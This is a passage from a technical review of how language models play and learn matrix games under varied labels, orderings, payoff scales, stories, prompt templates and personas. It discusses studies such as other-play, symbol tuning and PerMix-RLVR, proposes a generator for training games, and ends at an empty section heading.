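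Two language models trained on similar text might both prefer "repeat what worked" to "switch after a success", which would break the tie without any agreement. Separate relabelling would then leave a useful preference intact, since the rule doesn't depend on the levers' names. A designer can test this by pairing models from separate training runs, as Hu and colleagues did. A high score between copies of one model would not show whether separately trained models break the tie the same way.

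### Using the meaning of actions

Other-play treats labels as arbitrary, but some carry useful information. A customer who shares no language with a shop assistant can wave a red hat to ask for strawberries. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that agents should learn to exploit similarities between what they see and what they can do.

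The idea was tested in a guessing game. The hinter and the guesser each hold five cards, all face up, and each card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. The hinter learns which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a hint. Both players earn 1 point if the guesser picks a card that matches the target. Random play earns about 0.28 points on average.

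An ordinary network receives the cards as input, but its possible actions are numbered outputs, so nothing in its design links the action of showing card 2B to the 2B in the other hand. Ma and colleagues built a network that also takes the features of each action as input and compares them with the cards on the table. They trained it by ordinary self-play and compared 20 pairs of agents for each method.

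| Method | Score with training partner | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary network with other-play | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Action features, all agents | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Action features, "similar" group | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Action features, "dissimilar" group | 0.72 | 0.71 |

With action features, the agents divided into two groups. Hinters in one group showed the card most similar to the target, while hinters in the other showed the card least similar to it. Agents that had not trained together coordinated well if they came from the same group, but almost never if they came from different groups. This is the same kind of tie as between repeating and switching. Other-play did poorly, but it used the ordinary network, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do with action features.

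Agents in the "similar" group also learned to make inferences that people find natural. Suppose the hinter holds 1B and 3C, the guesser holds 1B and 2A, and the hinter shows 3C. That card has no number or letter in common with either of the guesser's cards. But the hinter would have shown 1B if the target were 1B, so the target must be 2A.

Ma and colleagues then recorded hints from ten university students in 150 games. Other students guessed right in 75% of the games, and agents from the "similar" group in 77%. The agents had never trained on human data. However, training had produced two kinds of agent, and the researchers chose which kind to test with people. Telling which was the better partner required knowledge of human habits.

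The design also randomizes one part of a description while preserving another. Ma and colleagues shuffled the order of the cards so that agents could not use a card's position as a signal, but left the numbers and letters alone. A designer of text games could similarly list the options in a separate order for each player while keeping the meaningful names that both players see.

### What label-blind players give up

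People regularly use labels to coordinate. The economist Thomas Schelling called the options that stand out to everyone *focal points*. When two strangers try to name the same number between 1 and 100, they often choose 1, 50 or 100, while random choices would match only 1% of the time. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) studied how people coordinate this way in *The Nature of Salience*, using experiments with *pure coordination games*, where every successful match pays the same.

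In such games, a policy that cannot use labels can either randomize or choose an option that the payoffs make distinctive, such as the 0.9 lever. Choosing that lever gives up only 0.1 points, but when all ten levers pay 1 point, no lever has a distinctive payoff. Suppose one of the ten is red and 60% of people pull it. A player who knows this earns 0.6 points on average by pulling the red lever, while a player who ignores colour and picks at random earns 0.1.

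The loss is smaller in long games. With two equal levers, players who pull at random fail half of the time in a single round. Over many rounds, they can pull at random until they match and then stay with that lever, so they fail in one round on average.

Labels are less useful when the players' interests differ even slightly. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that people often coordinated on a salient label when the payoffs were equal, but that tiny payoff asymmetries caused many coordination failures. For example, suppose that matching on X pays 1 to the first player and 1.1 to the second, and matching on Y does the reverse. In the mixed equilibrium, the players match about 50% of the time, so there would be little sign that the labels helped.

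Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes increased coordination on the salient label in symmetric games but made no difference in asymmetric ones, where coordination stayed close to the mixed-equilibrium prediction. A policy that ignores labels would therefore lose the most when its payoffs match those of the people it plays with.

Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, found that players readily coordinated on an action that differed in kind from the rest when no action was prominent, but not when some were. A person might therefore overlook an option like the 0.9 lever if another lever was prominent, even though other-play would select the 0.9 lever.

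Language models already share some human focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice coordination questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and measured how often two randomly chosen players picked the same answer. When instructed to coordinate, a group of seven open-weight models was competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models had particular trouble when the focal answer depended on subtle cultural context.

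More reasoning didn't help. When the answers were shuffled, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification before defaulting to the first option in the list. That rule works only if the partner sees the same order, so shuffling the list separately for each player during training would discourage it.

Asking the models for the answer most *culturally relevant* to people was more effective, and raised their coordination to the human level or above. Asking for the most salient answer had little effect. The models evidently had relevant cultural knowledge that they didn't use by default. Training that relabelled every coordination game separately for each player would never reward them for using this knowledge, and might teach them to ignore it even with human partners who see the same labels.

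## Training on random payoff matrices, and adding labels and stories

Tennant and colleagues trained their model on a single payoff matrix, so it could do well just by learning which answer had earned reward. Drawing a new matrix for every training example prevents this. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with two-player *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

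Nie and colleagues first tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, before any further training. It solved the named textbook games perfectly. With random matrices and no names, it solved 34% of 2×2 games, 18% of 3×3 games and 2% of 5×5 games. Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered the 2×2 figure to 10%. They conclude that the model recalls the answers to famous games and cannot compute answers to new games.

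Some of the gap may come from the answer format. The model had to reply with only a JSON object, a strict data format, listing a probability for every action. Under the same rule, the larger Qwen3-32B gave a valid answer 8% of the time and solved almost nothing. But in *TMGBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that Qwen3-32B correctly listed the equilibria of about 99% of 2×2 games presented as plain payoff tables. Their task was easier because it covered only equilibria in which neither player randomizes, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the format may matter too.

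### Measuring distance from equilibrium

Nie and colleagues scored answers by *exploitability*, which measures how much the players could gain by abandoning their proposed strategies. Let A be the matrix of the row player's payoffs, p the row player's probabilities and q the column player's. Then

Exploit(A, p, q) = maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ.

The first term is the most the row player could earn against q. The second is the least the row player could earn by playing p. They are equal only at a Nash equilibrium, where exploitability is zero. To get the reward, Nie and colleagues divide exploitability by twice the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs, then subtract the quotient from 1.

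For example, suppose two players play matching pennies for 1 point. The row player, who wants the coins to match, shows heads 70% of the time, and the column player shows heads 50% of the time. The row player cannot average more than 0 against this strategy, but the column player could always show tails and reduce the row player's average to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Exploitability is therefore 0.4. Dividing by 2 × 2 gives 0.1, so the reward is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

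This scale is compressed. The first term can't exceed the largest payoff in the matrix, and the second can't be less than the smallest, so the divided exploitability is at most 0.5 and even the worst valid answer earns a reward of 0.5. Nie and colleagues count a game as solved if the divided exploitability is below 0.10, so the 70% player does not quite solve the game.

### Solver answers and exploitability rewards

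Each training game was a new 2×2 or 3×3 matrix of random whole numbers from −9 to 9, which the program then rescaled. All entries came from the same distribution, so every ordering of the rows and columns was equally likely without a separate shuffling step, and a rule such as "choose the first row" had no advantage.

Nie and colleagues compared two ways of training. In the first, a standard program computed an equilibrium for each matrix, and the model learned to reproduce it. In the second, the model wrote eight answers per game and received only a reward for each, based on its exploitability. The second method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which an automatic check of the answer supplies the reward.

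The table shows the percentage of games solved, with the standard deviation over three training runs. "Best of 4" counts a game as solved if any of four answers succeeds. The maximin rule, which involves no learning, picks the row with the highest minimum payoff and the column with the lowest maximum.

| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, best of 4 | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
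| Maximin rule | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| Solver answers, best of 4 | 100 ± 0 | 97 ± 4 | 61 ± 9 | 32 ± 9 |
| Solver answers, first answer | 100 ± 0 | 84 ± 9 | 33 ± 7 | 12 ± 3 |
| Exploitability reward, best of 4 | 85 ± 12 | 66 ± 22 | 37 ± 22 | 18 ± 9 |
| Exploitability reward, first answer | 77 ± 21 | 50 ± 26 | 21 ± 18 | 7 ± 3 |

Both methods improved the model on matrices larger than any in training. But achieving the best-of-4 figures in practice would require already knowing which of the four answers is best. On first answers at 5×5 and 7×7, the solver-trained model did only slightly better than the maximin rule, and the reward-trained model did worse. Results also varied widely between the reward-trained runs, which solved 58%, 40% and 14% of 5×5 games with four attempts.

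Nie and colleagues also embedded 3×3 games in 12×12 matrices by adding actions that no sensible player would choose. The solver-trained model solved 95% of these, compared with about 1% of ordinary 12×12 games. It had evidently learned to ignore irrelevant actions, although here it could recognize them by their extreme payoffs alone.

Games with payoffs drawn from a bell curve instead of whole numbers were a harder test. One reward-trained model solved 83% of the 8×8 games, and one solver-trained model solved 50%. When Nie and colleagues repeated the test with three training runs and 100 games, the reward-trained models averaged 36%, with a standard deviation of 29 points, and the solver-trained models averaged 49%. Playing every action with equal probability also works surprisingly well on such games. It solved every 20×20 game, because the random payoffs in a large matrix average out. A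 designer should therefore check how a policy that ignores the payoffs would score on each batch of games.

Training on solver answers can introduce a framing effect. If every payoff is zero, every strategy is an equilibrium, but a typical solver returns only one, such as the first row and first column. A model that copies these answers learns to prefer the first action in tied games. The exploitability reward is the same for every equilibrium, so it neither teaches this preference nor removes it from a model that already has it.

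### What the invariance test measures

Nie and colleagues tested whether their trained model treats equivalent games alike. Randomly permuting the rows and columns changed the reward by 0.019 to 0.054 on average, and shifting or rescaling the payoffs changed it by 0.029 to 0.044. They conclude that the model approximately respects the symmetries required of any game-solving method.

These differences matter more than they appear to. Valid answers earn between 0.5 and 1, and a game must score above 0.9 to count as solved. A change of 0.054 is more than half of the 0.1 between that threshold and the maximum score.

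The test also compares rewards rather than strategies. Consider a model that puts 70% on the first row in matching pennies, where the first row is heads. If the rows are swapped, it still puts 70% on the first row, which is now tails. Its reward is 0.9 both times, so the test shows no difference, although its probability of showing heads has fallen from 70% to 30%. Comparing rewards is reasonable for judging a solver, because two different equilibria can be equally good. To measure payoff-invariance, Nie and colleagues would have needed to translate the strategies back to the original game and compare them, as the Jensen–Shannon measure from the first section does.

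They give no figure for the untrained model either, so the result doesn't show that training produced the stability. Some of the measured difference may also be noise, since a model that samples its answers will vary even on the same prompt. Repeating identical prompts would have shown how much.

The prompts contained only numbers, without labels or stories, and the model answered with probabilities listed by position. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether the model would play the same way if the rows were called Cooperate and Defect.

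### Building the symmetry into the network

Symmetry under reordering can also be part of a network's design. A solver f that takes payoffs u and returns strategies is *equivariant* if

f(ρu) = ρf(u)

for every reordering ρ of the actions. In other words, reordering the game reorders the answer in the same way and changes nothing else. Duan, Ma and Deng (2023), in *Are Equivariant Equilibrium Approximators Beneficial?*, describe several networks with this property, including a neural equilibrium solver by Marris and colleagues (2022) for games with any number of players.

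*Orbit averaging* makes any solver equivariant by running it on every reordering of the game, translating each answer back to the original order, and averaging the results. For the model that puts 70% on the first row, the translated answers are 70% heads and 30% heads, which average to the correct 50%. Duan and colleagues prove that for two-player zero-sum games, averaging never increases expected exploitability if all orderings are equally likely. Nie and colleagues' random matrices meet this condition, so averaging their model's valid answers could not increase expected exploitability. A 2×2 game has four orderings, but a 5×5 game has 120 × 120 = 14,400, so in practice a designer would average over a random sample.

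Duan and colleagues also prove that averaging never raises their bound on the number of training games a solver needs. Intuitively, an equivariant solver doesn't have to relearn the same game in each order.

The drawback is that an equivariant solver cannot choose between actions that the payoffs don't distinguish. Swapping both players' actions in the previous section's coordination game leaves the matrix unchanged, so an equivariant solver must give each action equal probability, and the players match only half of the time. Duan and colleagues show that such a solver can never return either of the two equilibria in which the players always match.

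The loss can be much larger. The game below is Duan and colleagues' example with a small constant set to 0.1. The first two actions reward matching, and the third is a safe option. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.6 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0.6 |
| **Safe** | 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

If two players who can't tell Left from Right mix them equally, each earns 0.5 but could earn 0.6 by switching to Safe. The only equilibrium that treats Left and Right alike is for both to play Safe, which earns 0.1 each instead of 1. The players can avoid this loss by using a shared signal, such as a traffic light, to choose their actions. Duan and colleagues prove that equivariant solvers for such *correlated* equilibria can always match the best total payoff of other solvers.

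A language model reads a game as a sequence of words, so its architecture does not guarantee equivariance even to row order. No known set of permutations covers all the ways to rewrite a story, either. Invariance therefore has to come from training on varied descriptions, and it will only be approximate. The advantage is that a trained model can still use a shared label to pick Left.

### A generator for training games

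Random matrices take care of the payoffs and the order. A generator for language-model training could add labels and stories in eight steps:

1. Sample a payoff matrix and a strategy for the other player. Keep the game only if one action is clearly the best response.
2. Permute each player's actions at random.
3. Draw a positive number a and any number b, and replace each payoff x with ax + b.
4. Draw a label for each action without looking at its payoffs.
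5. Draw a story and a unit of payment, and write the prompt, including what the other player is expected to do.
6. Check that the prompt implies the intended payoffs and no others. If it fails, return to step 5.
7. Give the prompt to the model and translate its answer back into the original action.
8. Score that action with the original payoffs, and update the model.

If U(c) is the expected payoff of action c, a simple score for the chosen action is

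r = (U(chosen) − U(worst)) / (U(best) − U(worst)).

With two actions, the better one always scores 1 and the worse one 0, however close their payoffs are. This helps training override the model's original label preferences even when the payoff difference is small. The score works only when the other player's strategy is known. In a zero-sum game without a stated opponent, exploitability can replace it, but the model then has to report probabilities for its actions. If two models train together on a coordination game, each needs its own labels, for the reasons in the previous section.

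The multiplier in step 3 should cover a wide range, including values that produce decimals, because of the scale effects that Han and colleagues found.

### Drawing the labels

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, developed a neutral-labeling protocol that a generator can adapt. They normally called the two options F and J. To check their results, they drew two random letters of similar frequency in English, randomized the order of the options, and stated payoffs in points, dollars or coins. They also tried two cover stories, a cooking competition and a collaborative project, without changing the payoffs.

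GPT-4's behaviour was fairly stable under these changes. When its opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma defected once and then always cooperated, joint cooperation stayed at or below 10% in every combination of label, order and unit except two that used coins. Several smaller models were unusable because they chose whichever option came first more than 95% of the time.

A 2026 successor, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, applied the protocol to 25 models and 38 games. Its author registered tests with cover stories and different goals but did not run them at scale.

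The successor's six letter pairs are enough to balance an experiment, but they give only 12 labellings for training. Drawing pairs from all 26 capital letters would give 650. A designer could reserve six letters for testing, train on the 380 labellings that use the other 20, and test on the 30 that use only reserved letters.

Using only neutral letters as labels may not be enough, because a model that never sees "Cooperate" in training isn't trained to ignore the word's associations. The generator should therefore sometimes use familiar words as labels, and let each word label either action.

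*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* offers some evidence that labels affect models' choice of action more than their beliefs about the opponent. When the researchers reversed the labels A and B or replaced them with Z and Y, the models' beliefs remained about equally accurate. The bias towards the letter A appeared in the choice of action. If this holds more widely, rewarding the final choice under varied labels targets the step that labels affect.

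### Drawing and checking the stories

TMGBench is a ready source of stories for all 144 types of 2×2 game in which each player ranks the four outcomes from worst to best without ties. Of these types, 108 have one equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, 18 have two and 18 have none. GPT-4o wrote five stories for each type, 720 in all, on 20 topics such as business, ecology and sports. People reviewed each draft, and GPT-4o revised the ones with errors.

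Stories made the games harder for several models. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 86% of the plain games that have no equilibrium without randomization. On the story versions, its accuracy fell to less than a quarter of that.

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes each game in 40 alternative ways, changing the setting and wording but keeping the actions and payoffs. ChatGPT wrote most of these descriptions. Stories by a single model are likely to be similar in style, so a designer could reserve whole topics for testing and add stories by human writers.

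Step 6 is the hardest to automate. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 14 models on games set in realistic scenarios. Stating the payoffs explicitly raised equilibrium choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 7.7 percentage points and lowered choices that were best for the players overall by 10.6 points. In 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs and no story, the models chose the equilibrium 91% of the time. A model that gives weight to harm described in a story isn't necessarily misreading the game. If the generator penalizes the model for departing from the matrix, it teaches the model to disregard that harm.

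Two automatic checks by a second model would catch many bad stories. The model could read each story with the numbers removed, rank the outcomes for each player, and reject the story if the ranking contradicts the matrix. It could also look for affected bystanders, future meetings, promises or stated goals that the payoffs leave out. To check the whole collection, the designer could train a simple classifier to guess the best action from the stories and labels alone. If the classifier does better than chance on new examples, the framings still contain a spurious cue.

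### One game in two framings

One TMGBench story, based on a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from 1 to 4, shows why the check is necessary. Sarah owns a small coffee shop and can keep prices steady or lower them. Mark runs a large chain and can expand into the area or maintain current operations. The table gives the row player's payoffs for this story and for a second framing that uses the letters T and N and payoffs ten times larger.

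| Row player, other player | Payoff | Letter framing | Coffee-shop framing | Rank in Sarah's preference list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | T, T: 30 | Keep prices, expand | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1 | T, N: 10 | Keep prices, maintain | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | N, T: 40 | Lower prices, expand | 4 |
| Defect, defect | 2 | N, N: 20 | Lower prices, maintain | 2 |

Suppose the other player always defects. In the letter framing, T earns 10 and N earns 20. If the model answers N, the generator translates this back to Defect. In the original game, Defect earns 2 and Cooperate would earn 1, so the score is 1. In the coffee-shop framing, Mark maintains current operations, and the model's Defect action is labeled "Lower prices". A payoff-invariant policy answers N in the first framing and "Lower prices" in the second.

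But the published story also includes a list of Sarah's preferences, and two of its ranks are swapped, an error that human reviewers did not catch. According to the list, if Mark maintains current operations, Sarah gets 3 by keeping prices steady and 2 by lowering them. A model that follows the list would keep prices steady and score 0, even though it correctly read what it was told. The swap also changes the equilibrium from lower prices and no expansion to steady prices and no expansion.

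The numbers in the story's narrative match the matrix, but they are hard to believe. Sarah struggles if the chain stays away and does better if it moves in, and Mark's cooperative action is to "expand aggressively". A model that relies on ordinary business sense would get the game wrong. Swapping the two actions' payoffs, as step 2 requires, can easily produce such a story. It is safer to build stories around choices with no obvious consequences of their own, such as which of two envelopes to open, and to use richer stories only with payoffs that suit them.

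### The closest published training runs

No published study appears to have trained a language model on isomorphic games with varied stories and then tested it on held-out framings. The closest is *GIFT* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 models on classic matrix games, among other tasks, with prompts worded in several ways. It also added 100 to the payoffs or subtracted 100 from them, which preserves every best response, and multiplied some matrices by −1, which reverses the players' preferences and so creates a different game.

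Training on matrix games alone raised the success rate in those games from 7% to 44% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 40% to 64% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Transfer to noughts and crosses was inconsistent. The smaller model improved from 1% to 34%, while the larger one fell from 40% to 23%. The smaller model's score on a test of social reasoning rose from 28% to 64%, but training on mathematics raised it to 66%, so the gain did not depend on strategic content. Lyu and colleagues do not compare the same game under familiar and new framings.

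*Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that, after training on economics problems, played equilibrium strategies more often in games it had not trained on. This is encouraging evidence of transfer between tasks. But a model can play equilibrium strategies more often and still change its choice when the labels change.

No existing result shows whether varied stories add anything to varied labels, but a fairly inexpensive experiment could test this directly. A researcher could train three copies of a model on the same random matrices, one with fixed labels, one with random labels, and one with random labels and stories. All three would then play the same new games with reserved letters, reserved topics and plain prose. Comparing the second and third copies would show the effect of adding stories.

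## Varying prompts, labels and personas while training language models

Outside games, researchers have trained language models on varied labels, prompt templates, personas and instructions, and tested them on wording that was not in the training data. In these experiments, the right answer stayed the same when the wording changed, and it never depended on another player.

### Arbitrary labels in place of familiar words

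In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), Wei, Hou and colleagues trained Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models that had already learned to follow instructions, on classification tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels. Each training prompt contained several solved examples, such as sentences marked as positive or negative, followed by a new item to classify. They removed the instructions and replaced "positive" and "negative" with labels like "foo" and "bar", drawn from about 30,000 numbers, words and letter strings. The model could therefore work out what a label meant only from the examples in the prompt.

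Training covered 22 datasets. The table shows average accuracy on 11 others, with instructions in the prompt. The arbitrary labels in the test were also new to the models. Random guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model size (parameters) | Natural labels, before | Natural labels, after | Arbitrary labels, before | Arbitrary labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9% | 57.6% | 42.4% | 58.2% |
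| 62 billion | 74.3% | 75.5% | 57.0% | 71.4% |
| 540 billion | 82.2% | 84.4% | 70.7% | 80.0% |

All three models became much better at using labels they had never seen. The smallest became worse at using natural labels, possibly because it overfitted to the symbols. A small model trained only on games with neutral labels could similarly get worse at games described in ordinary words.

Another test resembles swapping the words Cooperate and Defect. Wei and colleagues exchanged the natural labels, so that the examples marked positive sentences "negative" and negative sentences "positive". A model that learns from the examples should apply the exchanged labels to a new item. Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below chance because they kept to the usual meanings. Symbol tuning raised their scores by 26.5 to 34 points, but on average only to about chance. The models clearly followed the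 exchanged labels on only some datasets.

Symbol tuning never used familiar words with swapped meanings, so neutral labels alone seem to weaken old associations without removing them. This supports the previous section's suggestion of using familiar words to label either action in some training games. Games should be easier, since the prompt gives each action's payoff and the model doesn't have to infer it from examples.

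When Wei and colleagues mixed relabelled symbol-tuning data with ordinary instruction data, a mixture with about 16% relabelled data was enough for most of the improvement on arbitrary labels. The ability to follow swapped labels kept improving as that share rose. Training on only one or two datasets improved results with arbitrary labels but lowered them with natural ones, which is a reason to relabel many games and not just the Prisoner's Dilemma.

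### What unseen prompt formats can cost

Two policies that differ only on framings absent from training have the same expected training reward. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to how much reward is at stake.

Their proposition compares two policies that give correct answers in the requested format on every training prompt. One test prompt asks for a format that never appeared in training, such as a new way of marking the final answer. The first policy gives the correct answer in an old format, and the automatic check rejects it. The second policy uses the new format. Both are optimal in training. If the new format makes up a share m of the test prompts, their average test rewards differ by

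m · (R_max − R_min),

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1 and an unseen format in 30% of prompts, the difference is 0.3.

The same reasoning applies to a policy that picks the wrong action in an unseen framing. The proposition establishes only that *some* optimal policy has this weakness, and training may well find one without it.

Tang and colleagues also prove a *coverage bound*. For any policy, the average rewards in training and testing differ by at most

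(R_max − R_min) · η,

where η is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions of prompts, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of prompts. Suppose training uses five templates equally often, and the test uses those five and five new ones equally often. The old templates have probability 1 in training and 0.5 in the test, so η is 0.5. The average reward can change by at most half of its range.

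If none of the test prompts appeared in training, as with a held-out framing, η is 1 and any result satisfies this bound. Even a template that differs from a training template by one comma counts as new. Good performance on held-out framings therefore has to come from similarities that the model detects, which the bound does not account for.

### One template, five templates and a more elaborate method

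Tang and colleagues tested their ideas on models that answer questions about images. They compared ordinary RLVR on one prompt template, RLVR on five templates, and a method they call Prompt-Invariant RLVR. The full method also uses the five templates, and makes two further changes:

- The reward distinguishes a wrong answer (0) from an answer in the wrong format (−1), with 1 for a correct answer and a very small bonus for meaning.
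- A search procedure looks for small changes to the model's internal representation of the instructions that lower its reward. The model then trains under those changes, with a penalty if its output shifts.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVista, a math test with images. The varied prompts came from a pool of up to 15 templates with the same meaning.

| Training | Usual template | Varied templates | Change |
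|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 69.6% | +1.2 |
| One template | 70.1% | 65.7% | −4.4 |
| Five templates | 70.0% | 69.3% | −0.7 |
| Full method | 68.6% | 68.9% | +0.3 |

Five templates were enough to remove most of the drop. The full method has a slightly better figure in the last column, mainly because it gained less on the usual template. Under varied templates, it scored a little below the model trained on five templates, and the untrained model scored highest. A designer who measures only the change between framings can miss these differences in score.

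The full method looks better on some other tests. On questions about medical scans under varied templates, it scored 73.4%, compared with 69.7% for five templates and 66.3% for the untrained model. Over all seven tests, the average change was −2.9 points with one template, −1.1 with five and −0.1 with the full method.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the new reward or the search to be necessary once the templates vary. Average accuracy on three exam-style tests changed by −2.3 points with ordinary training, −0.9 with the new reward and the search but only one template, 0.0 with five templates and the new reward, and +0.6 with all three. This comparison has no run with the five templates alone, but the main results for that model average −0.6 on the same tests. The full method is only 1.2 points better, and Tang's team treat differences below about 1.5 points as inconclusive.

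They also changed the questions themselves, for example by turning multiple-choice questions into open ones. On MathVista, every trained version of the model lost 47 to 49 points. The untrained model also lost 47, so most of the drop is probably because the questions were harder. Designers who rewrite matrix games as long stories will need the same comparison with an untrained model, since a model may do worse just because the payoffs are harder to find.

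### A random persona for each problem

A *persona* is a role that the prompt gives the model, such as a mathematician or a carpenter. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training can stop an irrelevant persona from harming a model's performance in mathematics without making the model worse at role-play.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained in two ways on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with a reward for correct answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) used no personas. PerMix-RLVR differed only in adding a random persona to each problem's prompt. The reward did not depend on whether the model stayed in character.

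The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a harder set of problems, under 16 personas that were not in the training set. The last column is a score for keeping a consistent identity in PersonaGym, a role-play test graded by language models.

| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Average | Role-play consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 42.5% | 3.19 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 34.0% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 3.06 |
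| Random personas | 41.0% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 3.41 |

Ordinary RLVR made the model somewhat less sensitive to personas but slightly worse at keeping an identity. Training with random personas did better on both measures. Average accuracy barely differed between the two methods, so nearly all of the benefit came from improving the personas that had done worst.

### Why random personas might help

Oh and colleagues explain these results with a simple model in which a persona affects only the style of an answer, and the style affects the chance of getting it right. Let μ(s) be the original model's chance of solving a problem in style s. If training reaches the optimum, the new frequency of a style is proportional to

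original frequency × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · μ(s)],

where β is again the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Training therefore acts as a filter that favours styles in which the model reasons well, even though the reward ignores style.

Suppose a careful style solves 80% of problems and a childlike style solves 20%. A kindergartener persona makes the model childlike 90% of the time, so its accuracy is 26%. With β = 0.5, training on this persona would raise accuracy to 72%, while the model would still be childlike 77% of the time. It would mostly learn to give correct answers in a childlike style. With an expert persona that makes the model childlike 10% of the time, accuracy would rise from 74% to 95%, so the accuracy gap between the personas would shrink.

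Ordinary RLVR trains the model only on the styles it uses without a persona. According to Oh and colleagues, what it learns may not carry over when a persona calls for a different style. Training with random personas gives the model practice in many styles.

Some of the evidence fits the theory, which predicts that training with random personas should roughly preserve the model's original style because the reward doesn't depend on style. Ordinary RLVR lowered PersonaGym's score for speech habits, the most direct measure of style, from 2.44 to 2.13, while training with random personas left it at 2.44.

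It doesn't predict the rise in role-play consistency above the original level, from 3.19 to 3.41, unless answers in character were also more often correct. The claim that ordinary RLVR weakens role-play also needs qualifying, because ordinary RLVR lowered two of PersonaGym's five scores but raised the other three, and the overall average rose from 2.76 to 2.79. With random personas, the average was 2.87.

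The theory also implies that training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for every persona. On GSM8K, training with random personas raised the best persona's accuracy from 84.9% to 87.0%. The same factor would raise the worst persona's accuracy from 81.1% to 83.6%, but it actually rose to 84.9%. On MATH500, the best persona's improvement implies only about 31% for the worst persona, which actually reached 41%. This comparison is rough because the theory applies to each training problem separately and these figures are averages. But the worst persona's extra improvement may mean that the model learned something broader than which styles suit which problems, such as how to solve a problem properly with any persona.

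Training on written solutions can also reduce sensitivity to personas, without a reward for correct answers. On MATH500, the worst persona's accuracy was 68% of the best one's after ordinary RLVR, 76% after training on answers written by Qwen3-32B, and 81% after training on the solutions supplied with GSM8K. On an easy programming test, ordinary RLVR lowered this ratio from 74% to 72%, while training with random personas raised it to 77%.

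The most stable model on MATH500 was the one trained on the supplied solutions with random personas in the prompt. Its accuracy was 33.0% with the worst persona and 35.3% with the best. The ratio of these averages is about 93%, though Oh and colleagues report 88%. Its average accuracy was only 34.2%, well below the untrained model's 42.5%, which shows that high stability can come from doing equally badly under every persona.

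### Reworded instructions for a robot

The clearest evidence that varied wording works comes from simulated robots. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In the main set of ten tasks, the arm must pick up a particular black bowl and put it on a plate. The model had learned each task from a single wording, and its success rate fell from 85.6% to 47.6% when the researchers reworded the instruction.

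They trained it further on the same demonstrations, replacing the original instructions with 210 paraphrases, or 21 per task. A control model had the same amount of extra training with the original wording. All versions then attempted the tasks from the same 250 starting positions.

| Model | Original wording | Paraphrases | Held-out paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
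| Extra training, original wording | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Extra training, paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

Training on paraphrases removed the measurable penalty, while extra training alone, tested as a control, did not. The result also held for more conversational paraphrases that the model had never seen, and a second training run gave similar results. The estimate is uncertain by a few points in either direction, so a small penalty could still exist. Typing errors, which the training paraphrases did not include, still lowered success by 6.8 points, compared with 28.8 before. The 6.8-point loss was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several kinds of rewording.

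Li and colleagues also tried penalizing the model for choosing different actions under the original and reworded instructions. The penalty made no measurable difference. Success was 81.6% on paraphrases and 81.2% on held-out ones, slightly lower than without it, but the gap was small enough to be chance. Training on paraphrases had already made the model's responses to the two versions similar.

Combining several wordings after training worked much less well. The original model succeeded 53.2% of the time when the researchers queried it with three paraphrases and used the most central of the three actions. Averaging a game-playing model's answers over several framings has the same limitation, because it can cancel only errors that differ between framings.

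A language model had checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, but one of the researchers then reviewed 240 of them and judged that 78, almost a third, changed the task. Leaving these out hardly affected the results here. The same problem could matter more in automatically generated stories for games, where a changed meaning could reverse the best response, as the error in the coffee-shop story did.

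### Robust to rewording, or not reading at all

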